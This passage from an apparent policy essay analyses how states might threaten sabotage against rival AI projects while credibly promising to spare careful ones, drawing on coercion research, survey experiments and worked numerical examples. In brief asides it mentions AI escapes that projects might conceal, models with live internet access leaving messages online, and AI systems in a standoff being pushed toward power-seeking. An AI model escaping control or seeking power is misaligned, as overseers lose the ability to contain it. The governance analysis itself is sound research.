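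Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise less believable. He accepts that severity can partly make up for a weak promise. In the example, doubling the harm to 200 would make compliance worthwhile again. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 under a severe threat, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But severity is less reliable when the demand is for careful AI research, because a harsh threat can backfire if care brings too little protection, as in the earlier comparison of fast and careful routes.

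A coercer might also have reasons to punish a target that has complied. It may have wanted war all along and used the negotiations as cover, as Japan did in 1941. It may want to exploit a target weakened by concessions, or to impress others. In 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew's release, to deter other potential hostage-takers. A government that feared several AI projects might likewise want to punish the first, even if it complied, to deter the others.

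Governments seem to give assurances much less attention than threats. Pauly counted about 13 times as many threats as coercive assurances in the National Security Strategy documents that the United States has published since 1987. These documents address many audiences besides the targets, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what American diplomats say in private.

### Experiments on the American public

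In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the president during a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. If the president refuses, China will challenge American forces in the region. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the area and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam about other islands or pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

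Respondents judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces even if the United States gave in. They also chose among four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it whatever the cost. The table shows the average changes, adjusted for characteristics such as age and party.

| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat (0–4) | Belief in China's promise (0–4) | Willingness to resist (0–3) |
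|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

Military superiority made China's threat more believable and its promise less so, as the assurance dilemma predicts. A good record made the promise more believable without noticeably weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. This suggests that a powerful state can earn trust without first becoming weaker.

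Greater power still helped China on balance, since it made respondents less willing to resist. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that a threatener whose threats everybody already believes might gain little from more power and lose more through distrust.

A promise may also do little to calm a public that has already suffered harm. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) presented 1,761 Americans with a dispute over American military operations in the East China Sea. Support for using force to assert American claims was 40% among those who read only about the dispute and 64% among those who also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war was 42% in the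 first group and 58% in the second.

To test whether people might have reacted this way because the attack revealed how hostile China was, the researchers wrote two versions of a story in which a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes. In one, the plane narrowly missed an American plane. In the other, the planes collided and the American pilot died. Support for force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision, even though the Chinese pilot had behaved in much the same way. Willingness to bear economic costs also rose, but the changes in tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war were not statistically significant. When the American pilot died in a storm instead, respondents were no more willing to fight than those who had read only about the dispute. Dafoe and colleagues think harm from an opponent makes people want to defend their country's honor and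 its reputation for standing firm.

They tested deaths, not verbal threats, so their results apply best to a threatener that has begun to punish. A strike on a data center that killed its staff could make the target's public more determined to continue. Secret sabotage that killed nobody would probably be less provocative, but the target would find it harder to tell whether the sabotage had stopped.

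Neither experiment shows how leaders would behave. The respondents risked nothing, answered in a few minutes, and learned about China's record from a clear summary. A leader would have to interpret an ambiguous record with the help of spies, advisers and private talks, and might lose office after a mistake. Leaders can also resist public anger. Dafoe and colleagues point out that President Kennedy refused to retaliate when Soviet forces shot down an American plane during the Cuban missile crisis. Both experiments also tested how Americans respond to Chinese pressure, while many proposals for AI would have the United States put pressure on Chinese leaders.

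In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) repeated their analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had college degrees, as a rough stand-in for policymakers. In this group, a good record reduced willingness to resist by about 50% more than in the full sample, and military power no longer had a clear effect. This is what we would expect if experienced people think further ahead, but these respondents are still very different from heads of government.

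### Several demands and one penalty

Pauly gives three reasons why even a sincere coercer might punish a target that complies. In disputes between rivals, the most common is probably that the coercer has several demands but only one penalty. Schelling noticed that his children defied him when they could see that he was "mad already". A state that gives in on one issue may likewise suffer the same penalty over another.

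In 2023, Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue. The money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its release. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. Iran had released the detainees as agreed but lost the reward because of a different dispute.

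Pauly's remedy is to give each demand its own penalty, so that meeting one demand reliably ends one punishment. This also shows a government's sincerity, because setting its other grievances aside takes political capital, which a government looking for an excuse to attack would be less likely to use. Pauly developed his remedies from nuclear disputes, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

Taiwan complicates such assurances between the United States and China. Pauly warns that American complaints about trade, espionage and human rights could already become mixed up with deterrence over Taiwan, and a threat about AI safety would add another complaint. To keep the AI threat separate, the United States would have to promise not to sabotage a carefully run Chinese project even during a crisis over Taiwan. That promise would be hard to make and even harder to believe, because China's military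 might be using the project's models. A promise limited to peacetime would be more believable, but it would not be very reassuring to the project's leaders if they expected a crisis within two years.

Chip controls present a similar problem. If the United States used export controls both to punish China for refusing inspectors, as AI Frontiers proposes, and to hold back China's military, China could expect the controls to stay in place even after it admitted inspectors. Pauly suggests North Korea has reason to worry about something similar, because the United States could relabel its nuclear sanctions as missile or human rights sanctions. To reassure China, the United States could divide the chip controls into two sets, lifting one once inspectors were at work and saying openly that the other would remain for military reasons. China would gain less than it wanted, but it would know what it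 would get for complying.

Penalties for unsafe AI research are easier to keep separate from other disputes when they are public. A government can publish its reason for an export rule, but the operators of a data center that suddenly loses power can't tell from the outage whether the cause was unsafe research, espionage or a dispute over Taiwan. A threatener that wanted projects to believe its promise to spare them if they complied would therefore have to admit to its sabotage, at least privately, and say which demand it was enforcing.

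Demands can also multiply over time. In Pauly's account of the months before Pearl Harbor, Japan twice offered concessions to end the American oil embargo. President Roosevelt answered the first offer with two new conditions and the second with ten, and Japanese leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the embargo. AI safety standards will have to change as the technology does, so a target may be unable to tell an honest update from a new excuse. A threatener could reduce this doubt by applying new rules only to training runs that begin after it announces them, but a run already under way could then continue under rules that no longer seemed adequate.

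### Allies and agencies that could attack on their own

A target may believe one government's promise and still expect an attack from another. In 1757, during the Seven Years' War, the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of Fort William Henry and agreed to let its 2,300 British defenders leave. His Native American allies, who had expected plunder and had not accepted these terms, attacked the retreating column. Pauly calls such actors spoilers. They want more from the target than the coercer does, and they can punish it without the coercer's permission.

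Coalitions often make the problem worse. A threatener recruits allies to make its threat more believable, but each ally is also one more state that could attack a compliant target. The danger is greater under MAIM, where any alarmed rival might attack. Suppose each of five states has an independent 5% chance per year of attacking a compliant project, which gives the project about a 23% chance of being attacked each year. A promise that cut one state's chance to 1% would lower the total only to about 19%, while equally good promises from all five would lower it to about 5%.

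An ally that would attack any project close to superintelligence undermines a threatener's assurance that it will punish only unsafe conduct. The threatener would have to settle this disagreement before issuing its threat, perhaps by offering the ally a share of the inspection reports or a say in the safety standard. It could also refuse to give the ally intelligence about where to strike. The target would see little of this, but Pauly suggests that it may find the threatener's serious conversations with allies more convincing than assurances it receives directly.

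Spoilers can exist inside a government too. A military cyber command, an intelligence agency and a legislature might each be able to impose a penalty. One remedy is to require a single official to approve every operation against foreign AI projects, and to tell the target who that official is. A penalty might also fall because a message arrived late. In 1940, a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam. The city was surrendering, but his order to hold back the bombers came too late, and they destroyed part of it. Malicious code that activates on a timer could likewise punish a project that had complied, unless the threatener can reliably switch it off.

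### What a confession gives away

A target may also refuse to comply because complying would reveal more than the threatener already knows. A project that admitted inspectors might have to disclose a past AI escape or a hidden cluster of chips, and the threatener might then make new demands or decide the project was too dangerous to tolerate. Pauly notes that a target can have this fear even when the threatener is honest. A government can sincerely promise restraint and then change its mind because of what it learns.

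One proposed way to get a target to admit what it has done is to tell it what the coercer already knows. Suspects under interrogation are likewise more willing to admit to something that investigators can already prove. American and British officials did this with Libya in 2003, when they shared intelligence about its secret nuclear purchases.

A threatener could do the same with AI. Suppose it believed that a Chinese company was training a model with live internet access. It could show the company network records as evidence, and say it would not punish the company for that incident if the company admitted to it and stopped the practice. The company would then risk less by confessing. It could also use the evidence to correct a mistake, such as by showing that the traffic came from a different system.

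Sharing the evidence may make the target harder to monitor. Messages that a model left on a public website are safe to disclose, but disclosing internal records from a spy or a hacked computer would help the target close the leak, and the threatener would then know less about its conduct. Disclosure also shows a dishonest target how little it needs to admit. Pauly finds that Iraq in the 1990s tried to match its admissions to what it thought its opponents already knew. A threatener might therefore share its evidence about the incident it wants fixed and offer separate protection for anything else the target reports by a fixed date. The target would still have to trust the threatener to honor that protection after an alarming discovery.

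### Devices that could bind the threatener

The simplest assurance is a public pledge to spare a compliant project. Pauly explains that leaders who make promises in public stake their reputations on them, and that dictators, too, can face consequences at home for breaking their word. But Cebul and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on how much such consequences matter, and some voters might reward a leader for attacking a feared rival's AI project.

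The Cuban missile crisis is Pauly's best example of a pledge that worked. Pauly sides with a minority of scholars who think Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was enough, because Soviet archives suggest that Khrushchev was preparing to accept it without the secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Many accounts instead emphasize that promise or the American threat to invade. If Pauly is right, it helped that the Soviet Union could retaliate if Kennedy broke his word.

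Pledges also have to outlast the people who make them. The United States left its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, under a new president. When talks resumed in 2021, Iran wanted a written commitment that no future American government would leave again, and American negotiators replied that no democracy could give one. An AI pledge might not have to last as long, because it only has to cover the period when the project is vulnerable, which was 18 months for the careful route in the earlier example. A president could plausibly promise that much with three years left in office, but not with one.

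Another drawback of a public pledge is that it makes the threat public too. Dafoe and colleagues argue from historical cases that explicit, public coercion tends to be more provocative because backing down damages the target's honor. A threatener might instead make its demand in private and publish only a general rule, such as "We will not interfere with any AI project that holds a valid safety certificate." The rule would put the threatener's government on record and let the target apply for a certificate without seeming to give in to an ultimatum.

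An independent body could issue those certificates. The threatener could then no longer claim that a compliant project had broken the rules, and other governments could condemn an attack on a certified project as an obvious breach. But a certificate can't prevent an attack. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal even though the deal had international inspectors. Third-party verdicts are therefore most useful against honest mistakes and convenient excuses, and much less useful against a government that has decided to accept the blame.

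The threatener could make its promise more expensive to break by depositing a large sum that the target would receive if the threatener sabotaged a certified project. The holder of the deposit would have to be independent, since Qatar gave way to American pressure over the Iranian funds. The target would also have to prove who had attacked it, which is difficult after a cyberattack. If an attack were worth $50 billion to the threatener and the target could prove responsibility 40% of the time, the deposit would have to exceed $125 billion to deter the attack. Even then, a government that feared for its survival would probably attack and forfeit the money.

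Pauly proposes expiry dates for penalties already in force. Sanctions usually continue until somebody takes the unpopular step of lifting them. If they lapsed automatically, a government would have to act to keep them, and no politician would have to appear to reward an adversary. Chip controls imposed over a refused inspection could expire 30 days after inspectors confirmed that they had access. Expiry dates would not help with sabotage, which a government can resume at any time without a vote.

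Reciprocal inspection is stronger because it gives the target something to withdraw. If the threatener opened its own data centers on the same terms, then by attacking a compliant project it would lose access to its rival's projects and expose its own to retaliation. Pauly argues that promises between equals are more believable because each side can punish the other for cheating. The threatener's inspectors would also find it easier to defend a standard that their own country's companies met. But inspectors in a data center would not see preparations for sabotage in a military headquarters, so reciprocity could deter the threatener from breaking its promise but would not warn the target if it planned to. Reciprocity would also restrain the two sides less if either stopped being vulnerable.

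Pauly's ideal is a threat that loses its force when the target complies. Turkey came close in 2016, when it threatened to send Syrian refugees to Europe unless the European Union paid toward their care. The threat weakened once the money had housed the refugees in Turkey. Some AI safety demands could work similarly, since isolating a training cluster and securing model weights also help keep saboteurs out. A project that complied would then not have to rely entirely on the threatener's word that it would be spared.

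This would weaken the threatener's hold over the project's later conduct. Revealing inspections would strengthen that hold, since they make a project easier to attack. A threatener could therefore ask for isolation and weight security first, and for the most revealing inspections only after it had opened its own sites. Otherwise, the target would have to trust the threatener before it had kept any promises.

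## When the threatener fears a safe rival's success

Barnett and Scher note that states have two motives for sabotaging a rival's AI project. The rival might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and dominate everyone else. A threat triggered by unsafe conduct addresses only the fear of lost control. It exempts developers who can control what they build, and those developers are also the best able to dominate.

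How much safety work reassures a threatener depends on which outcome it fears more. Its expected loss from leaving a project alone is

loss = (1 − p) × L + p × D

The rival keeps control of its AI with probability *p*. The threatener loses *L* if the rival loses control, and *D* if the rival succeeds and stays in control. It attacks if it expects to lose more by leaving the rival alone than by attacking, counting the risk of war. The table gives four invented cases in which the expected loss from attacking is 40 and safety work raises *p* from 80% to 95%.

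| What the threatener believes | L | D | Loss at 80% | Loss at 95% | Effect of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's success would leave it weaker but secure | 100 | 30 | 44 | 34 | Prevents an attack |
| The rival's success would threaten its independence | 100 | 60 | 68 | 62 | Too small to matter |
| Domination would be as bad as lost control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| An accident would mainly hurt the rival | 10 | 45 | 38 | 43 | Provokes an attack |

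A conduct trigger works as intended only when the threatener could tolerate the rival's success. The last case covers modest accidents, such as a ruined training run, which a hostile government might welcome. As *p* approaches 100%, the loss approaches *D*. A threatener therefore has reason to spare a perfectly safe project only if the project's success would harm the threatener less than attacking would.

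### Why a sincere promise might not last

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible attacker. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China will therefore act to prevent this, delaying American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, so all three together are about 25% likely.

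None of the three claims requires the American project to be careless. Delaney mentions that an uncontrolled AI could disempower China too, but considers this no better for China than American dominance. The danger of American dominance comes from the gap between the two countries' capabilities, which a well-run project could widen as much as a reckless one.

Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". On this view, proving that a bid for dominance is well managed does not excuse it. They add that American assurances of a superintelligence's peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Their claim is plausible for a government that openly seeks total power, but it could also excuse an attack on a company that had merely made a better model than its competitors.

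Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. Inspectors might strengthen that restraint by certifying that a project was safe. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. Inspectors who confirmed that people were properly supervising such a cycle would also confirm that it was happening.

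Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. Suppose two states each hold 50 of the 100 units of influence between them. If the rival's project succeeds, the threatener could keep only 10. If it attacks now, it would lose 15 and keep 35. The rival could promise to leave it 40, which would be better for both states than a war. But once the rival had superintelligence, it could take 30 of those 40 at little risk. The threatener therefore attacks, even though neither side has misjudged the other. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, credit the political scientist Robert Powell with a standard account of how power shifts can cause conflict in this way.

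The target's growing strength makes the threatener's promise hard to believe, as the threatener's own strength does in the assurance dilemma, and a careful project may foresee this. Suppose the project in the earlier example has nine months left. Its managers could cut that to three by skipping the remaining tests, which would lower the chance of avoiding an accident from 95% to 80%. If the threatener attacks projects that cut corners at a rate of 5% a month and careful ones at 1%, finishing carefully has a 0.79 chance of success, against 0.67 for rushing. If the threatener panics and attacks careful projects at 5% too, the chance for finishing carefully drops to 0.55, while rushing stays at 0.67. The threatener's past restraint doesn't help, because the managers compare only the risks still ahead.

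The rival could try to prove that it would not dominate anyone. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do so and find that most familiar signals are weak. A sacrifice usually shows sincerity because a bluffer would be less willing to make it, but a state that planned to dominate would make it too, since it would gain the most from avoiding an attack in the meantime. Safety inspections are poor evidence of intentions because a would-be conqueror also wants an AI it can control.

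Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI itself, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any successor without the same rule. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rule that survived in every successor would best calm a rival, but it could make accidents more likely, because developers need to be able to change an AI's goals when they turn out to be wrong.

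Reassurance is easier if the threatener is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that its rival will get one, or that the rival would use it for conquest. If it thought each of these was 50% likely, it would put the chance of domination at 12.5%. A promise that lowered only the last probability to 20% would reduce the chance of domination to 5%, which might be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest add that the promise may only need to last until the threatener catches up. Delaney also doubts that a dominant United States would necessarily crush China, since the United States would lose the gains from trade and some Chinese nuclear weapons might survive.

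### Adding a limit on dominance

A threatener could reduce its fear of a safe rival by also demanding that the rival not get too far ahead. The simplest version caps the leader's advantage at, say, six months. This fits Delaney's account of the danger, because China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI stays nearly as good as America's.

A cap on the lead is a progress trigger, but unlike a fixed limit on capability, it can reward care. A project nine months ahead could spend four months on tests while its rival caught up, which would bring its lead within the six-month cap and reduce its exposure to attack.

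This works only if the two governments can roughly agree on who is ahead, and Rendall and colleagues expect them to disagree. A project that expected one sudden breakthrough might still rush past the cap, hoping to finish before anyone could respond. The laggard could also exploit the leader's pause by cutting corners, so the rules on unsafe conduct would have to apply to the laggard too.

Parity in AI between two countries would not reassure the others. A pact that kept China and the United States level, for example, could leave Russia facing two dominant powers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

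Countries that cannot keep up could instead receive access to the leader's AI. Sharing the benefits would also weaken the motive to race, as Tan's model of the final stage suggested. But the leader could cut off access once it no longer feared an attack. If it handed over the weights, recipients could keep using the model but could also strip out its safeguards. Access to one model would not protect them from the next, so the leader would have to share each system before using it to build a successor. The threatener could then check a series of smaller promises while it was still able to respond, rather than rely on one large promise about the future.

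Joint control of computing power would give the threatener something to withhold even after the project succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a way to stabilize MAIM. Patell and Guest describe how the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little influence, and use them remotely. If the United States tried to conquer another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent this, the United States would have to overpower the host and the state it was attacking at the same time.

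This addresses the commitment problem better than parity or shared access does, but only while the project depends on those chips. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for further progress. The United States could also copy the AI to chips at home. And a foreign government with an off-switch might use it against a project only because the project had succeeded. This would break the threatener's promise as surely as an attack would, at less risk to the threatener. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

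### Pressure toward an outcome both sides prefer

A leading state will probably see these limits as concessions. In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes using pressure to move a rival toward an arrangement that would benefit the rival too. Advanced AI would design and build defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with systems for verifying that the weapons could not easily be used to attack. If defense became much stronger than offense, a state could tolerate a rival with better AI because that AI would no longer enable conquest.

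Drexler illustrates the incentives with a table of payoffs. If both sides cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each gambles between gaining 100 and losing 100. A state would have to be more than 97.5% sure of winning to prefer that gamble to cooperation. It could still gain 5 by cheating a cooperative partner. But if discovery led both sides into an even gamble, worth zero on average, a chance of discovery above 5% would make cheating worth less on average than cooperating.

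The result depends on Drexler's assumption that AI will make everyone so rich that conquest adds little. Drexler admits that the numbers may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or regaining sacred territory. If a government valued domination at 200 instead of 100, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 70%.

Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction from Schelling. A threat commits the speaker to a punishment they might rather not carry out, while a warning describes what they would do anyway or what will happen without any punishment. "We will bomb your data center if you skip safety tests" is a threat. "If you build weapons that could disarm us, we will build more missiles" is a warning, because a frightened state would do that anyway. Warnings are easier to believe and less provocative.

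Warnings are a poor substitute for a conduct trigger, however. A warning is believable because it reflects the speaker's real interests, and a state that fears domination has an interest in stopping a careful rival as well as a careless one. An honest warning would therefore also apply to a rival that succeeds safely. The target would at least learn early that safety alone would not protect it.

The greatest weakness of coercive cooperation is that its defenses need very capable AI, so the states would have to get through the most dangerous part of the race before they had them. Drexler also expects distrust, ignorance of the option and military habit to be obstacles. He would treat refusal by a state that understood the offer as a sign of possible hostility, but such a state might refuse only because it doubted that the defenses would work.

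### Pledges and resilience instead of threats

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) proposes abandoning threats of sabotage altogether. He and colleagues at RAND have questioned whether such threats are credible or stable. Under his alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, China and the United States would pledge not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure more resilient.

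The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive in small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant AI would need time to test discoveries and manufacture products, and in fields such as biology and strategy, intelligence alone might achieve less than people expect. No single advance would then let one state subdue another. In the earlier formula, *D* would stay low at each step, and resilience would lower it further. Mazarr also objects that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, depends on threatening to attack first.

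If Mazarr is right about the pace of AI progress, threats triggered by unsafe conduct also become more believable, because a threatener could tolerate a careful rival's success. If he is wrong, his pledges face the same commitment problem as any other promise. Mazarr accepts that pledges alone would be weak and that a single, profound threshold could change his assessment. Rendall and colleagues think that AI systems that write code for AI research may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. That possibility makes it risky to count on gradual progress, though it doesn't prove that a sudden leap is coming.

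Parts of the strategy also conflict. Hiding and dispersing data centers would protect them from attack, but it would make them harder to inspect and could look like preparation for a bid to dominate. Trying not to fall behind could lead each side to speed up whenever the other did. Mazarr proposes no penalty for a country that gained time by neglecting safety.

### Slow progress on both sides

Delaney proposes a version of MAIM in which China and the United States increase their capabilities slowly and safely together, while the threat of sabotage remains. Both countries would observe a capability limit that rose on an agreed schedule. This limit would be another progress trigger, but a project would gain nothing by reaching it early, since it would have to wait there. If the next increase were 12 months away and careful work took ten, managers would have no reason to skip tests, but they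 would have one if the work took 14. The schedule should therefore follow the pace of careful development, including the time inspectors need.

The greater temptation would be to ignore the schedule and try to win in secret. The arrangement could hold if a breakout to a decisive lead took eight months and the other side needed three months to detect it and two to stop it. If AI sped up research until a breakout took four months, the arrangement would fail unless detection and response became faster too. The two states would have to hold AI progress to a pace that verification could match. Delaney warns that without confidence in verification, each side would feel pressure to defect first.

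A long standoff could also create safety problems. *Against racing to AGI* notes that each side would want AI systems that strongly favored it and could police its rival, which might encourage those systems to seek power. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last decades. The states would need to use the time to agree on how to share control, or they would face the same commitment problem later with more capable AI.

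A threatener that cannot accept a rival's dominance should state its limit in advance, alongside its safety rules. A careful project could then plan to slow down or share its work as it approached the limit, instead of learning near the end that its safety certificate no longer protected it. Some projects would still cross the limit by accident, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do. These projects would need time to disclose the breakthrough and pause before any penalty applies, just as projects that report an escape need protection.

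## Graduated penalties, accidental escalation and channels for warning

Developers will sometimes break a safety rule by accident, and a threatener will sometimes punish a project that broke none. A penalty therefore has to outweigh what violators gain, yet do little harm when either side has made a mistake. The obvious solution is to start with a mild penalty, make it harsher if the target continues the violation, and end it once the target complies.

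A mild first penalty deters the target only if it expects worse to follow. Suppose skipping tests saves a project six months, and the threatener has prepared three penalties that would delay it by one, three and nine months. If the target plans to ignore them all and sees a 50% chance that each penalty will lead to the next, it expects to lose 4.75 months (1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 9), so skipping the tests still pays. If it sees an 80% chance, it expects to lose about nine months and does better by running the tests.

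The target could also skip tests until the first penalty arrives and then resume testing. It would lose one month but keep whatever time it had already saved. To prevent this, the threatener would have to keep the penalty in place until the target had run the tests it skipped.

### The escalation ladder

MAIM's escalation ladder runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattack and physical attack to wider hostilities, which could hit targets unrelated to AI. MIRI sees several advantages in climbing it step by step. The target gets chances to back down, and the threatener can find out whether mild measures work before it tries harsher ones. The threatener also shows its resolve gradually, so the target may take it more seriously by the time it threatens something drastic.

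Hendrycks and Khoja want the early steps to show a rival that it has crossed a line. They also argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project deters no matter who causes the loss. These claims are hard to reconcile, since managers can't learn from an anonymous fault which rule they broke. For a conduct trigger, the lowest step should probably be a private warning without sabotage.

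Escalating through graduated penalties also takes time. Suppose each step takes three weeks, so that the target can reply and the threatener can check whether it has changed course. A threatener that discovered a recursion two months before its end, as in the earlier example, could complete only two steps and would be tempted to skip the milder penalties. A threatener responding to a project's lack of a working halt system would usually have time for every step.

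### Penalties a government can take back

A threatener could use reversible penalties, such as withholding chips or suspending cooperation, before resorting to any sabotage. The table compares these penalties with the steps in MAIM's escalation ladder. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Penalty | Can the threatener undo it? | Who else it hurts | Danger of wider conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending cooperation | Yes, often within days | Researchers and companies in both countries | Low |
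| Withholding chips | It can resume shipments but not give back lost time | Other chip users and the sellers | Fairly low |
| Covert sabotage | Partly, if it damages no equipment | Anyone who shares the affected systems | Moderate, and higher in a crisis |
| Open cyberattack or physical attack | Often not | Customers, neighbors and possibly staff | High |
| Wider hostilities | No | Both populations | Very high |

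Reversible penalties reduce the harm done by mistakes. Suppose a threatener wrongly punishes one careful project in ten. If it withholds chips and each mistake delays the project by one month, a careful project's expected delay is 0.1 months. If it instead destroys a data center that takes a year to replace, the expected delay is 1.2 months. A careful project has more reason to trust a threatener that withholds chips, even though the error rate is the same.

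A government can only withhold chips that it would otherwise supply. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed American chips were still not moving to China in September 2026, so threatening to stop those shipments would have had little force. The United States could let the chips through as a reward for accepting inspection, and would then have something to withdraw. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. That would be a much heavier penalty, and after a long delay in a close race, renewed deliveries might not let the target catch up.

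Access to American AI models would be easier to switch off and on again. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists this access and chip controls among the issues the two governments' AI talks need to address. However, losing access might not hurt a Chinese developer with good models of its own.

Suspending safety cooperation would be a mistake. If the threatener stopped sharing test methods, the target might be less able to work carefully, and if it stopped answering messages about incidents, neither side could clear up a misunderstanding. The two governments could agree to continue those exchanges during any dispute and suspend only commercial benefits.

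### When sabotage only slows a project

David Abecassis's MIRI essay bases its observations about sabotage on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Secret sabotage by both sides settled into a stable pattern of slower progress, and Abecassis had not yet seen even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes stop AI development.

These games are weak evidence about the real effects of sabotage because their results partly depend on what the organizers assume, but the essay also gives technical reasons to expect delay. AI hardware is spread across many sites and operators, and the operators could cut the power before an attack reached most of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

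Delay may not be enough to stop a state that wants to dominate the world, but it could still make a project more careful. In the version of the worked example where care adds 24 months to a 12-month project, rushing is the better choice even without a threat, with a 0.71 chance of success against 0.66 for the careful route. If sabotage doubled the length of the fast route, rushing's chance of success would fall to 0.63, and the careful route would be better.

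That works only if the saboteurs leave careful projects alone. If they also doubled the length of the careful route, its chance would drop to 0.46. If they then halved the speed of the target's rival, cutting its monthly chance of finishing first from 1% to 0.5%, the figures would return to 0.71 and 0.66. Mutual sabotage like that in the exercises could therefore give all the projects more time but no added reason to be careful.

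### The threat that leaves something to chance

If mild penalties fail, the threatener has to threaten something that would hurt both sides. A threat to start a war over a data center is hard to believe, because the war could ruin the threatener too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a way around this problem, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener raises the risk of a disaster that it doesn't fully control, and keeps it high until the other side gives way.

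Schelling illustrates this with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over unless the other rows, the other has little reason to believe the threat, since both would drown. But the first can start rocking the boat, which might capsize without anyone choosing it. Governments can do something similar by putting forces on alert or sending them close to an opponent's, where an accident or misjudgment could start a fight.

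Some invented numbers show why this might work. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war, the target would lose 30 by complying, and the threatener would lose 40 if the target defied it. The threatener would never choose a war to avoid a loss of 40, but it would accept up to a 4% risk of one. The target should comply to avoid any risk above 3%. A risk between 3% and 4% would therefore give the target reason to comply and still be acceptable to the threatener, though in practice nobody can set the risk of war that precisely.

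The threat is believable because the threatener shares the risk with the target. That risk becomes a problem for a conduct trigger when it also falls on targets that comply. In the boat, the rocking can stop as soon as the other person rows. But forces on alert take time to stand down, and a war that began over one reckless laboratory could also destroy a careful one in the same city.

In the worked example, war's share of the total risk can decide whether care is the better choice. Suppose a fast project faces a 5% monthly risk of destruction, with two percentage points from sabotage aimed at unsafe projects and three from a war that would destroy any project. A careful project faces only the three points from war, and care is still the better choice, with a chance of 0.46 against 0.39 for the fast project. If war accounts for 4.5 of the five points, the careful project's chance falls to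 0.35 and the target does better by rushing, even though the fast project's risk is still 5%. As before, this assumes that a project is out of danger once it finishes.

A government under pressure could also let its AI project take more risks and wait for its opponent to become frightened, since a loss of control would endanger every country. The threatener would then have to act more recklessly than its target or drop its demand for care.

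### Which risks can stay with violators

A threatener can control when a penalty starts. It can promise to raise no alert and carry out no sabotage until a project has refused or failed an inspection, had time to respond, and continued anyway. It can also choose penalties that affect only that project, such as withholding its chips, rather than interfering with a power supply or cloud service that careful companies also use. It has less control over when the penalty ends, although it can publish the steps it would take to stand down.

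Large training clusters break down often, and a project that knows it is under threat may mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Suppose a cluster has 20 serious accidental failures a year and its engineers expect one act of sabotage. Any given failure then has about a 5% chance of being sabotage. If they expect ten acts of sabotage during a crisis, the chance rises to 33%, even though the failure itself looks the same. Compliant projects have breakdowns too, so the government of a compliant project could mistake a broken cooling pump for sabotage and retaliate.

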